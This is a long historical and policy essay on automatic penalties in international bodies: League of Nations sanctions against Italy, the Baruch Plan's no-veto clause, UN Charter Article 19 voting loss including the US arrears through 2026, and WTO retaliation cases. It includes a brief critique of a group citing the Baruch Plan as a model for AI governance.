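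Under other resolutions, pressure would increase by steps, with a cutoff of food as a last resort. A Wellington newspaper reprinted the full text during the Italian crisis (Papers Past, *Economic Sanctions*). The Council would recommend a starting date and a joint plan, and some states could postpone their part if that helped the common plan or reduced their losses. According to Taylor, the commission had proposed that the Council "fix" the date, but the Assembly would only let it recommend one. The resolutions also urged governments to pass the necessary laws in advance. France, for example, had told the League that it would need special legislation to ban imports or seize goods.

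After 1921, Article 16 was default-on in law, but in practice each member decided for itself whether to apply it. This weakened the penalty, but it also left the accused with nothing to veto, because the members no longer needed a common decision. Beneš tried to restore the Council's authority through the Geneva Protocol of 1924, which would have obliged states to apply sanctions once the Council called for them. Britain rejected it in March 1925. Its foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, said it was unwise to take on new liabilities while certain great states remained outside the League.

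### Italy, 1935–36

Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow League member, on 3 October 1935. Four days later a Council committee reported that Italy had gone to war in disregard of the Covenant. The Council's president asked each government for its own judgement, and all except Italy agreed with the report. Italy's objection had no effect on the others. Within days about fifty states in the Assembly had also agreed, but Austria, Hungary and Albania, all close to Italy, refused to.

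Between 11 and 19 October a committee of the participating governments agreed on five proposals. Members would stop selling arms to Italy, refuse it loans and credit, ban nearly all imports from it, withhold certain materials useful in war, and help each other with the losses. The withheld materials included rubber, tin, aluminium and nickel. The main trade measures took effect on 18 November, 46 days after the invasion.

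The list left out oil, coal and steel. The committee had chosen goods whose supply League members largely controlled, and the United States, the world's biggest oil producer, was not a member. In November the committee agreed in principle to add oil if other suppliers would cooperate, but kept putting off the decision. Britain also left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. In December the French press revealed a plan by the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, to end the war by giving Italy large parts of Ethiopia. Hoare resigned, but the plan had already cast doubt on whether the League's two leading members meant to defeat Italy.

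On 12 February 1936 a group of League experts estimated that an oil embargo would take about three and a half months to work if the United States kept its sales to Italy at their earlier level. If the embargo had started with the other measures on 18 November, Italy would have run short in early March, two months before its army entered Addis Ababa on 5 May. An embargo begun on the day of the experts' report would have worked only in late May, after the capital had fallen. Both timelines depended on American companies limiting their sales, which they had been increasing.

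The sanctions hurt Italy. Its exports fell steeply and it spent much of its gold on imports, although the war was also expensive and Italy had begun losing gold before the sanctions. But Italy could still trade with Germany, the United States and the neighbours that had refused to take part, and its reserves only had to last until its army won. In early July 1936 the Assembly recommended ending the sanctions, and members lifted them on 15 July even though Italy kept Ethiopia.

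### Whether the rule or its members failed

There is a strong case that the members failed. Within four days they found that Italy, a permanent member of the Council, had breached the Covenant, and nearly all of them accepted a duty to act. The Covenant required them to end all trade with Italy, but they imposed only partial sanctions. They held back for strategic reasons more than procedural ones. France wanted Italy as an ally against Germany, and Britain feared that an oil embargo would provoke an Italian attack on its Mediterranean fleet. Benito Mussolini, the Italian leader, encouraged that fear.

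Article 16 did have a serious fault, though. It required the same total cutoff from every member, including those that bordered the offender or depended on its trade, and members had shown in 1921 that they would not promise this. Their resolutions that year made partial compliance look respectable. The members' choices were still the main cause of the failure, but a drafter could have predicted them. The automatic trigger worked, and it probably made the finding against Italy quicker and harder to avoid, but it could not make Britain and France willing to risk a war over Ethiopia.

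### Early warning in the Acheson–Lilienthal report

After Hiroshima, American officials faced the same problem with a much more dangerous weapon. In January 1946 the UN created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states to work out international controls. Dean Acheson of the State Department led the committee that prepared American policy. A board of mostly scientists, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, advised it. In March they published the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

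The report proposed an international authority to own and run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, but it contained no sanctions. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, explains that the board expected a violation to lead to war but considered the response a political matter outside its competence. The proposal would make a violation visible early, because a government that wanted bombs would have to seize an international plant and expel the staff. The board estimated that this government would then need about a year to make enough weapons to be a serious threat.

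While drafting the report, one member of the group imagined how this would work in "Ruritania", an invented country. Its ruler sends soldiers to take over the plant. The other states ask what has happened to their inspectors and get no satisfactory answer. They then go to war with conventional weapons, bombing the plant first, without needing permission from the Security Council.

### Baruch's addition

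President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the UN. Baruch thought a warning alone offered too little security. By one account he put the warning time at three months to a year, and he expected technical progress to shorten it. He wanted penalties that no state could veto. Wu records that Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz also had doubts, but Truman approved Baruch's version.

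Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946 in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He asked for penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" for the illegal possession or use of a bomb, the illegal possession or separation of bomb material, the seizure of the authority's plants, deliberate interference with its work, and dangerous projects without its licence. He accepted that these penalties conflicted with the veto in the UN Charter and asked for an exception for atomic energy only. His main reason was speed, since a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, and a long debate would use up that time.

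The plan was not fully default-on. According to Wu, a later American memorandum left the response to the Security Council, which would decide without a veto. The violator could not block a penalty, but a majority still had to vote for one. The version that most of the Commission supported was closer to an automatic penalty. A 1949 New Zealand parliamentary paper, digitised by the National Library of New Zealand, reprints its wording, under which the treaty would define the crimes and punishments in advance and no state could use a veto to protect a violator.

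The American memorandum also suggested a way for states to respond to a violation without a Council vote. Article 51 of the Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, and the treaty could define "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for an atomic one.

American officials argued that the proposal did not harm the Charter because states would join the treaty freely, and they were right about the law. But the United States had supported the veto in 1945 because it would not let others send American forces into action without its consent. A year later it asked the Soviet Union to give up similar protection, and Wu notes that American officials thought the Soviet Union or one of its allies was the most likely violator.

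### The Soviet objections and the vote

The Soviet government regarded the veto as the basis on which the great powers had agreed to form the UN. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, said in July 1946 that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members on questions of peace and security. The Soviet Union also knew that it had few supporters in UN votes, so without a veto, a majority friendly to Washington could lawfully have ordered action against it.

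Moscow's second objection was to the order of events. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once an adequate control system was working, and it never defined when that would be. Gromyko's counter-proposal, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, put it in a cable home, was to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks. Controls would come later. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly. The suspicion had some basis. In July Truman had written to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm, and that same month the Americans tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll.

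Inspection was a third difficulty. Foreign managers and inspectors would have worked inside Soviet industry and could have learned what to attack in a war. The Soviet position softened on this point, at least in public. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that in November Molotov suggested permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. Molotov wanted to place it within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had its veto.

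In late December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and in March 1947 the Council sent the question back to the Commission. The talks stopped in November 1949, two months after the world learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

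### The argument that punishment would mean war

Some Americans thought the veto clause was pointless even if Moscow accepted it. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, told Truman in a letter quoted in Papers Past's *Wallace Again* that the veto question was "irrelevant and should never have been raised". In a conversation recorded by the State Department, Acheson called the talk of enforcement "paper talk" and said that the peace forces planned in the Charter would be no good against a major power. He thought Baruch's emphasis on enforcement had led the United States into an insoluble problem.

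Suppose that the Soviet Union had seized a plant and started to build bombs. The only penalty likely to stop it in time was an attack. A Soviet veto could have denied Washington and London the Council's approval, but it could not have stopped them from attacking if they were willing to fight, and a majority vote would not have persuaded them if they were unwilling. The voting rule would have had little influence on the decision, which belonged to a few governments.

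Baruch could have replied that a state is deterred from a violation when it is certain to be punished. A paper in the State Department's atomic energy files argued that only fear of punishment would make states want to comply, and that a majority of the Security Council must be able to impose it. But a voting rule could not make other states willing to fight. A better reply is that the Council could have ordered a penalty short of war, such as a trade embargo, which might have had time to work if there was a year's warning. An embargo was unlikely to work against the Soviet Union, though, because it traded little and produced its own oil. Acheson's argument therefore seems right in this case, but it would be weaker for a great power that relied on imports.

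The weakness of early warning is that governments may not act on it. Italy openly built up its forces near Ethiopia for months before it attacked, and the other League members did not stop it. The Acheson–Lilienthal design would have given governments time to act but left the decision to them. Its advantage over Baruch's plan was that it did not require a great power to agree in advance to its own punishment.

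### Whether the veto clause sank the plan

The clause made agreement harder. Wu calls the veto over sanctions a major obstacle in the talks. She cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations, who thought that Baruch had let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Moscow could defend the Charter instead of explaining its resistance to inspection. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body take decisions by majority "in appropriate cases". The Americans did not pursue this, though Bechhoefer thought that asking which cases it meant would have moved the talks to a less sensitive question. Wu blames Baruch's rigidity, but he had resigned on 4 January 1947, so his successors probably share the responsibility.

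Without the clause, the two sides would still have disagreed over when the United States would give up its bombs, and the Soviet Union would still have feared foreign inspectors. More importantly, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. Such a late recollection is weak evidence by itself, but the date of the Soviet programme supports it. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, records that the Soviet Union justified its abstention in December 1946 by saying that the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

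The United States also had reasons to hesitate. According to Bechhoefer, it had sent home so many troops by January 1947 that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left it "naked". The no-veto clause therefore probably did not cause the plan's failure. The Acheson–Lilienthal version would very likely have failed too, although it would have tested Soviet intentions better because Moscow could not have objected to losing its veto.

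Recent writers on AI use the Baruch Plan as a precedent for controlling a dangerous technology. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, attributes the plan's failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It recommends building trust first, for example through shared technical standards and outside audits, and giving all signatories a share in the benefits of safe AI. Others in online debates about AI treaties fault Baruch for presenting a finished scheme before the parties had bargained, and prefer the later nuclear treaties, which dealt with testing, proliferation and arsenals separately.

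ControlAI's diagnosis fits the Soviet objections to inspection and to losing the veto. But it describes the loss of sovereignty in arms control as largely symbolic, which was not true in 1946, because the Soviet Union would have had to abandon its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. ControlAI also presents removing the veto as the way to make punishment swift and effective, without considering Acheson's objection that the punishment would be a war. Its preferred example, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, produced agreements in the 1970s with no punishment clause. Each side monitored the other with satellites and other means of its own, and could stop complying with the limits if it found a serious breach.

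## Article 19 of the UN Charter: losing a vote for unpaid dues

When Baruch asked the Soviet Union to accept penalties it could not veto, the country had already accepted a small one in the UN Charter. Under Article 19, a member that falls two years behind with its dues loses its single vote in the General Assembly, which now has 193 members. The text requires no decision to impose this penalty and makes no exception for the permanent members of the Security Council, whose veto does not apply in the Assembly. The Soviet Union passed the two-year limit in the 1960s but kept its vote. The United States has come close several times but has so far paid enough to stay below the limit.

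### The rule and its arithmetic

The Assembly sets each member's share of the UN's expenses. Under Article 19, reproduced in the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*, a member "shall have no vote" once its arrears equal or exceed its contributions for "the preceding two full years". The Assembly may still let it vote if the failure to pay is due to "conditions beyond the control of the Member". The penalty therefore takes effect when the arrears reach a set amount, and stopping it requires a vote to excuse the member.

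*Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations* (Schaefer, 2026), testimony to Congress by an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, puts a member's minimum dues at $34,504 for the 2026 regular budget and $5,386 for peacekeeping. The total is $39,890 a year. If it stays the same for two years, the limit for a state that owes the minimum is 2 × $39,890 = $79,780, and a state that pays nothing in that time loses its vote the following January.

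To get its vote back, the state only has to bring its debt below the limit. After three unpaid years it would owe $119,670, and a payment of just over $39,890 would let it vote again while still owing almost two years' dues.

### The crisis of 1964–65

The first serious test of Article 19 came from a dispute over peacekeeping costs. In 1956, after British and French vetoes had blocked the Security Council during the Suez crisis, the Assembly created a force to supervise the ceasefire in Egypt. In 1960 the Council sent a much larger force to the Congo, and the Assembly later took over part of its direction. The Assembly charged all members for both operations. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either, and France refused to pay for the Congo force.

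The Soviet government argued that only the Security Council could act to keep the peace, so only the Council could decide who paid. On that view, the Soviet veto would have covered the cost of peacekeeping too. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. In July 1962, in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, the Court held by nine votes to five that the peacekeeping costs were "expenses of the Organization", which members must pay in the shares the Assembly sets. It reasoned that the Charter gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace, which leaves some for the Assembly. Only the Council can order coercive measures against a state, but the Court did not regard these peacekeeping forces as such measures. The opinion was not binding, and the Assembly had not asked about Article 19. In December the Assembly accepted the opinion, but the Soviet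 Union and France still did not pay.

By 1964 the Soviet debt had passed the two-year limit, and France's was due to pass it on 1 January 1965. The United States demanded that the Assembly apply Article 19, arguing that "shall have no vote" left nothing to decide. The Soviet Union pointed to Article 18, which requires a two-thirds majority for "the suspension of the rights and privileges of membership". The United States replied that this phrase refers to the separate power in Article 5 to suspend members that face enforcement action. The American reading was better, since Article 19 mentions a decision only for excusing a debtor.

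Even on that reading, the Assembly's president would have had to enforce the rule by refusing to count the Soviet ballot at the first vote. Any delegation could have challenged his ruling, and the automatic penalty would then have depended on a majority vote of the Assembly. The United States was not sure of winning that vote, because many members feared that the Soviet Union would leave the UN.

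Both sides therefore avoided the question. The session opened in December 1964, more than two months late, and delegates agreed to deal only with business to which nobody objected. The president, Alex Quaison-Sackey of Ghana, consulted members privately and then announced the result. Delegates filled the vacant seats on the Security Council the same way, giving him their preferences outside the hall. In February 1965 Albania tried to force the Assembly back to normal voting. The Assembly voted by a huge majority to keep its arrangement, and the United States did not challenge that vote, on the ground that it was procedural.

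On 16 August 1965 the new American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, gave up the demand to apply Article 19, saying that the Assembly was plainly unwilling to do so. He added that if other members could choose which UN activities to pay for, the United States reserved the right to do the same for "strong and compelling reasons". The members then agreed not to raise Article 19 over the Suez and Congo debts, and normal voting resumed that autumn.

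The Soviet Union had no veto in the Assembly and had the weaker legal case, yet it escaped the penalty because the other members valued its presence more than the money. But the settlement covered only those two operations, so Article 19 still applied to all other debts.

### Routine use against smaller debtors

Applying the rule to smaller states has since become routine. The Secretary-General sends the Assembly's president the names of the members over the limit and the minimum each must pay. When reporters asked about the unpaid American dues in January 2026, a UN spokesman said that losing the vote was "not a decision of the Secretary-General" but a matter for the Charter, China Daily (2026) reported.

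The minimum payment needed to regain a vote can be small. According to Africanews (2021), the Secretary-General listed ten countries in January 2021, with minimum payments ranging from $6,733 for Niger to $16.25 million for Iran. Iran blamed American sanctions for blocking its bank transfers, and recovered its vote that June after paying. Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026) lists nine countries from a February 2025 letter: Afghanistan, Bolivia, Cabo Verde, Congo, Ecuador, Grenada, Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Venezuela. Venezuela needed to pay $115.7 million and still had no vote a year later.

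The Assembly lets a few of the poorest debtors keep their vote. In 2019, it accepted in *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* that the Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia could not pay. A state must apply before the June session of the Committee on Contributions, which advises the Assembly. In 2025, the committee recommended letting Bolivia and São Tomé and Príncipe vote until the end of the Assembly's eightieth session, according to the United Nations.

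This practice would make the evasion of 1964 harder to repeat. Quaison-Sackey had almost no precedent for refusing to count a permanent member's vote, but a president today could cite decades of it.

### How the United States kept its vote in the 1990s

The United States later used the freedom Goldberg had claimed. Congress withheld money from UN programmes it disliked, and in 1994 it capped American payments for peacekeeping at 25 per cent of the total, below the share the UN charged. By the late 1990s the United States owed more than $1 billion by the UN's count and was close to losing its vote. At the end of both 1998 and 1999, it paid enough to keep it.

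The United States made the second payment under the Helms–Biden law of 1999, which provided for paying off much of the debt in instalments if the UN lowered the American share and reformed its management. In December 2000 the Assembly cut the maximum share of the regular budget, which only the United States was paying, from 25 to 22 per cent. Schaefer calls the law the most prominent success of withholding money to obtain reform. The threat of losing its vote probably made the United States pay sooner, but the debt also gave it bargaining power.

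Congress's cap on US peacekeeping payments still adds to the debt. The UN now charges the United States 26.15 per cent of the peacekeeping budget, and the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) attributes more than $1 billion of arrears to the gap between that rate and the cap. Congress often waived the cap until 2017, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026).

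### The debt in 2025 and 2026

The United States paid none of its dues in 2025, the UN spokesman confirmed in January 2026. In February 2026 it paid about $160 million, less than 5 per cent of what it owed, according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026).

The United States made a larger payment in September. The Straits Times' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* reports that Washington sent $725 million for the regular budget on 15 September and had sent $102 million for peacekeeping a few days earlier. The money arrived the week before world leaders met at the Assembly. A UN spokesman, Farhan Haq, said that the United States was "no longer in jeopardy of falling under Article 19 for 2027".

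But the total debt hardly changed. The May figures below come from The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. The September 2026 figures come from Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which cites the Congressional Research Service.

| US debt to the UN | Regular budget | Peacekeeping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $2.04 billion | $2.2 billion | $4.24 billion |
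| 30 September 2026 | $1.31 billion | $2.95 billion | $4.26 billion |

The September payments cut the regular-budget debt by about a third, but new peacekeeping bills for the year that began in July probably cancelled the gain. The American debt matches a complaint India's delegate made in October, reported in Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch*, that one member owed over 90 per cent of the unpaid regular dues.

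### How near the limit is

For January 2027, the limit is the total that the UN charged the United States for 2025 and 2026. Schaefer puts the American bill for 2026 at about $2.2 billion. If the bill for 2025 was similar, the limit is about $4.4 billion, only slightly above the debt at the end of September. This estimate is too rough to show whether the debt will reach the limit, but Haq's statement is based on the UN's exact bills.

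Eugene Chen, a former UN official, reached a similar figure a year earlier. In October 2025, in casquebleu's *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, he expected the debt to exceed $5.3 billion in 2026 unless the United States paid, and thought about $1 billion might keep it under the limit. The three reported payments of 2026 total $987 million.

The earliest date on which the United States could now lose its vote is January 2028. The limit will then be the bills for 2026 and 2027 together. Since the 2027 bill adds the same amount to the debt and to the limit, it cancels out:

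minimum payment in 2027 = debt at the end of 2026 − bill for 2026.

If the debt is still $4.26 billion at the end of 2026, the United States must pay more than 4.26 − 2.2 = $2.06 billion during 2027 to keep its vote, roughly twice what it is known to have paid in 2026. A state can put off two years of dues indefinitely, but once it is near the limit it has to pay about a full year's dues every year to stay under it. Chen thought such payments highly unlikely and expected the country to lose its vote in 2027 or 2028, but the September payment has ruled out 2027.

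The United States says it owes much less than the UN claims. The Jerusalem Post reports that the country has withheld about $153.4 million as a matter of policy, including money for the Human Rights Council. The peacekeeping cap accounts for a larger part of the disagreement, $1 billion or more. If the UN wrote off that amount, the American debt would fall far below the Article 19 limit. But the UN counts the money as owed, and a state cannot reduce its dues by passing a domestic law.

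The United States would also struggle to get an exemption. In 2026 Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, told the Assembly's budget committee that one member was not paying "despite having the capacity to pay", according to the United Nations.

### What the United States would lose

The loss would apply only to the General Assembly. Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Lebanon, South Sudan Lose UN Voting Rights Over Dues* that Gabon lost its Assembly vote in January 2023 but could still vote in the Security Council, where it was serving at the time. Chen expects that the United States would also keep its Council vote and its veto. He thinks this would suit an administration that wants the UN to concentrate on peace and security.

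In the Assembly, the United States would lose its vote on the UN's budget and on each member's share of the costs. But the current shares run to the end of 2027, so the Assembly will probably set the next ones just before the United States could lose its vote. The United States is also often outvoted there already. Schaefer notes that, over more than forty years, other members have voted with it only about 35 per cent of the time on average.

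### Two readings of the record

Article 19 can be read as giving way to powerful states. No permanent member has ever lost its Assembly vote under it. When the Soviet Union's arrears exceeded the limit, the Assembly stopped voting. Venezuela lost its vote after exceeding the same limit. The United States owes more than $4 billion and can still vote, and in 2000 it had its share of the budget reduced while in debt.

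On the other reading, the rule makes powerful states pay just enough to keep their vote. The American payments of 1998, 1999 and 2026 fit this well, and the 2026 total was close to Chen's estimate of the amount needed. This suggests that the rule prompted the 2026 payment, but the administration did not explain the payment when Reuters asked, and an American official tied future payments to UN reform. The $725 million may also have been little more than a late annual instalment, since the American regular-budget bill for 2026 was $767 million, according to PassBlue's *We've Prevented a Crash, Says UN Controller About the Organization's Cash Woes* (2026).

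The first reading explains the Soviet case, because Moscow could not pay without accepting that the Assembly could charge it for operations it wanted the right to veto. The second reading explains American conduct better. Washington's dispute has mostly been about money and reform, so a mild penalty with a known date can affect how much it pays and when. Article 19 is some evidence that a default-on penalty can influence a permanent member, but only when that member can comply without giving up much.

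Compliance will cost the United States more in 2027. *Should the US keep paying billions to the United Nations?*, an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, already argues that Washington should not pay billions to preserve a single vote. If the administration agrees, the UN could apply Article 19 as written in January 2028 and still not receive the dues it is owed.

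## The World Trade Organization: retaliation unless everyone objects

Under Article 19, a large state risks losing one vote among 193. The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995 and now with 166 members, lets the winner of a trade dispute raise tariffs on the loser's exports, which can cost a large economy's exporters billions of dollars a year. The loser cannot veto this penalty. Faced with it, the United States has repealed laws and the European Union (EU) has rewritten its import rules for bananas. Since December 2019, however, a loser has been able to avoid the penalty by appealing, because the appeals body has no members to hear the case.

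### The loser's veto before 1995

The WTO took over the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty in which states promised each other to keep tariffs low. A state that thought another had broken its promises could ask for a panel of experts. But GATT members decided by consensus, so the accused state could block the panel, the adoption of its report and any permission to retaliate. In 1988 the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, admitted that this made a party judge and jury in its own case, but thought it equally illogical to deny a party the right to block a panel's interpretation of the law.

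GATT members authorised retaliation against a breach only once. American limits on dairy imports had hurt Dutch exporters, and in 1952 the Netherlands asked to cap imports of American wheat flour at 57,000 tonnes for the next year. The GATT record of the request includes a Dutch promise to drop the cap once the dairy limits ended. According to *Not So Member-driven After All* (Vidigal, 2025), a working party allowed 60,000 tonnes, and both governments abstained when the members adopted its report. The Netherlands never applied the cap.

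The threat of retaliation alone sometimes led a state to remove trade barriers. The Senate Finance Committee's *The GATT Provisions on Compensation and Retaliation* (1973), a study by the US executive branch, describes an American request in 1972 to retaliate against French import quotas. France then agreed to phase out all but one of them. This suited the United States because retaliation would not have helped the American exporters whom the quotas shut out.

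GATT also contained one default-on right. When a government temporarily raised tariffs to protect an industry from a surge in imports (a "safeguard"), exporting countries could withdraw concessions of equal value unless the GATT members disapproved. After the United States raised duties on carpets and sheet glass in the 1960s, the Community used this right to raise duties on American plastics, fabrics and paints. It lowered them after the United States restored some of its old rates.

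In the 1980s losing states blocked panel reports much more often, as Chang (2007) notes in *The Evolution and Utilization of the GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism*. The United States, a frequent complainant, increasingly imposed tariffs under its own law without GATT permission. The negotiators of the WTO agreed that members would give up the loser's veto and stop retaliating on their own judgement, and that in return a loser could appeal.

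### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* gives the formal decisions to the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits. A dispute that runs its full course has six steps:

1. The complainant asks for consultations. If they fail within 60 days, it may request a panel. The accused state can object once, but at the next meeting where the request comes up, the members set up the panel unless all of them agree not to.
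2. The panel, normally of three people, hears the case. If the parties cannot agree on the panellists within 20 days, either can have the WTO's Director-General appoint them. The panel should report within six months, or nine at most.
3. The members adopt the report within 60 days unless they all agree to reject it or a party appeals. On appeal, three of the Appellate Body's seven members review the legal questions within 90 days at most. The members then adopt their report, again unless all object.
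4. The loser has a "reasonable period" to comply. If the parties cannot agree on its length, an arbitrator decides, with 15 months as a guideline maximum.
5. If the loser has not complied by then, the parties negotiate over compensation. After 20 days without a deal, the winner may ask to retaliate.
6. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators set it, and their decision is final. The members then authorise the retaliation unless every one of them, including the winner, wants to reject it.

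Under the World Trade Organization's reverse consensus rule, retaliation is authorized unless every member objects, so a losing state would have to persuade its opponent to give up the case. The EU later adopted a weaker version, reverse majority voting, for its budget fines.

The winner usually retaliates by raising tariffs on chosen goods. The yearly amount of retaliation must be "equivalent" to the harm the breach does to the winner's trade. The winner should first try to retaliate in the same sector as the breach, then in other sectors under the same agreement, and only then under another agreement, such as by suspending protection of the loser's patents and copyrights. It must stop retaliating once the loser complies.

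Retaliation can begin after about 31 months if the WTO meets its target of 12 months from setting up a panel to a final ruling after an appeal. The other 19 months are 60 days for consultations, 15 months for compliance and 60 days for arbitration. Disputes often take several years longer, because the loser can pass a new law and the parties must then litigate whether it complies. The WTO normally awards nothing for harm done in the meantime, so a government that backs down just before retaliation begins escapes any penalty.

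### Cases against the United States and the European Union

The WTO has no permanent members with special voting rights, but the United States and the EU are the nearest equivalent in trade, and both have often been targets.

| Dispute | Target | Yearly amount of retaliation | Did the winner retaliate? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | EU | $191.4 million (United States); $201.6 million (Ecuador) | United States, 1999–2001; Ecuador did not | EU changed its import rules in stages |
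| Hormone-treated beef | EU | $116.8 million (United States); C$11.3 million (Canada) | Yes, from 1999 | EU kept its ban and admitted more hormone-free beef |
| Steel tariffs | United States | $2.2 billion (the EU's own figure) | No | Tariffs withdrawn in 2003 |
| Export tax breaks | United States | $4.04 billion (EU) | Yes, in 2004 | Repeal in 2004, completed in 2006 |
| Cotton subsidies | United States | About $829 million in 2010 (Brazil) | No | Payments to Brazil |
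| Meat labelling | United States | C$1.05 billion (Canada); $228 million (Mexico) | No | Repeal in 2015 |
| Aircraft subsidies | EU and United States | $7.5 billion (United States); $4 billion (EU) | Both did | Truce in 2021 |

President George W. Bush imposed the steel tariffs, of up to 30 per cent, in March 2002. The EU and seven other members complained and won. By then the EU had listed American goods for retaliation, including citrus juice and textiles from states that mattered to Bush's re-election. Because the tariffs were a safeguard, the EU could use the successor to the old GATT right without needing arbitrators to approve its figure. Bush withdrew the tariffs on 4 December 2003, days before the EU was due to act. The EU's threat was probably one of several reasons, since American firms that bought steel had also lobbied against the tariffs. The United States still had about twenty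 months of protection without incurring a penalty.

The dispute over American tax breaks for exporters ran under both GATT and the WTO. The European Community first complained in 1972. A GATT panel found against the tax breaks in 1976, and the members took five years to adopt its report. Congress replaced the scheme in 1984, and the EU challenged the replacement at the WTO. The EU won the right to retaliate in 2002. In March 2004 it put an extra 5 per cent duty on a list of American goods, which it raised by one percentage point a month. Congress voted for repeal that October, within eight months of the first duties, after resisting for decades while the penalty was default-off.

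The meat-labelling rules required American shops to show where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Meatpackers found it costly to keep foreign animals separate, so they bought fewer from Canada and Mexico. Arbitrators set how much the two countries could retaliate on 7 December 2015, and Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork eleven days later, before either country had raised a tariff.

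In the cotton case, the United States paid Brazil not to retaliate. Brazil had permission to suspend American intellectual property rights if its retaliation passed a certain level, which alarmed drug and film companies that had no stake in cotton. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, while it continued to subsidise its own. It stopped paying in 2013 and ended the dispute a year later with a final $300 million. Congress changed the cotton programme in 2014, but the penalty had not made it act promptly.

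The EU also put up with retaliation when compliance looked worse. It kept its ban on hormone-treated beef through a decade of American duties because European consumers' dislike of the beef outweighed exporters' dislike of the duties. In the banana dispute, a deal ended the American duties sooner, in 2001, but the EU did not settle with the Latin American growers until 2009. In the aircraft dispute, the EU and the United States had each won a case against the other over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing. They taxed each other's goods until 2021, then agreed to suspend the duties for five years without settling which of them had complied.

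### Antigua's unused right

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of roughly 100,000 people, had built an online betting industry. It complained that the United States had broken a promise to open its market by restricting foreign betting sites, and in 2005 the Appellate Body agreed in part. Antigua asked to impose $3.4 billion a year in retaliation. In 2007 arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, less than 0.002 per cent of American goods exports that year.

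Even that sum was hard for Antigua to use, because it imports much of what it consumes from the United States. Higher tariffs would have raised prices at home with little effect on American exporters. The arbitrators therefore let it suspend American intellectual property rights, for example by selling films without paying their owners. The members gave formal permission in January 2013. American officials called the plan government-authorised piracy and warned that it would frighten off investors. Antigua did not go ahead, and the United States kept its restrictions.

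The United States also tried to withdraw the commitment itself. WTO rules allow a member to withdraw a commitment on services if it compensates those affected, and in 2007 the United States agreed terms with the EU, Japan and Canada. It did not reach a deal with Antigua. Antigua had the same votes and legal rights as the EU, but few American companies would have lobbied Congress for it.

### How often losers comply

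Estimates of compliance depend on what each study counts. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa 1993) covered 1948 to 1989. Hudec's work showed that GATT members adopted the great majority of panel reports and that losers carried out most of those, although any of them could have used a veto. But governments knew about the veto when they chose which cases to bring. Horlick (2003) points out in *Economic Sanctions in the GATT/WTO World Trading System* that reverse consensus made it worthwhile to bring disputes that the loser would certainly have blocked before. He counts 275 cases from 1995 to December 2002, almost ten times the earlier rate. Because these cases were harder, a similar compliance rate under the WTO would be a better result than under GATT.

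In 2007 Bruce Wilson, then head of the WTO's legal division, reviewed the rulings that members had adopted up to that March. About nine in ten found a breach. Nearly all the losing members had promised to comply, and most had done so. This count treats a repeal after six years the same as one after six months, and does not measure whether the winner's exports recovered. It also cannot separate the effect of the penalty from a government's wish to preserve useful rules. Horlick thought that winners did not usually need sanctions to obtain compliance. The disputes in the table are therefore the ones that were hardest to resolve, and they make the system look less effective than it was.

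### Why large economies gave way

The winner applies the penalty at its own border without help from other governments, whereas the League depended on about fifty governments to restrict trade with Italy. Retaliation is also politically easier than most sanctions, since higher tariffs please the domestic producers who compete with the imports. But those producers then want to keep the tariffs. In 1964, after a dispute over European duties on chicken, the United States raised its tariff on light trucks to 25 per cent, and it still applies that rate.

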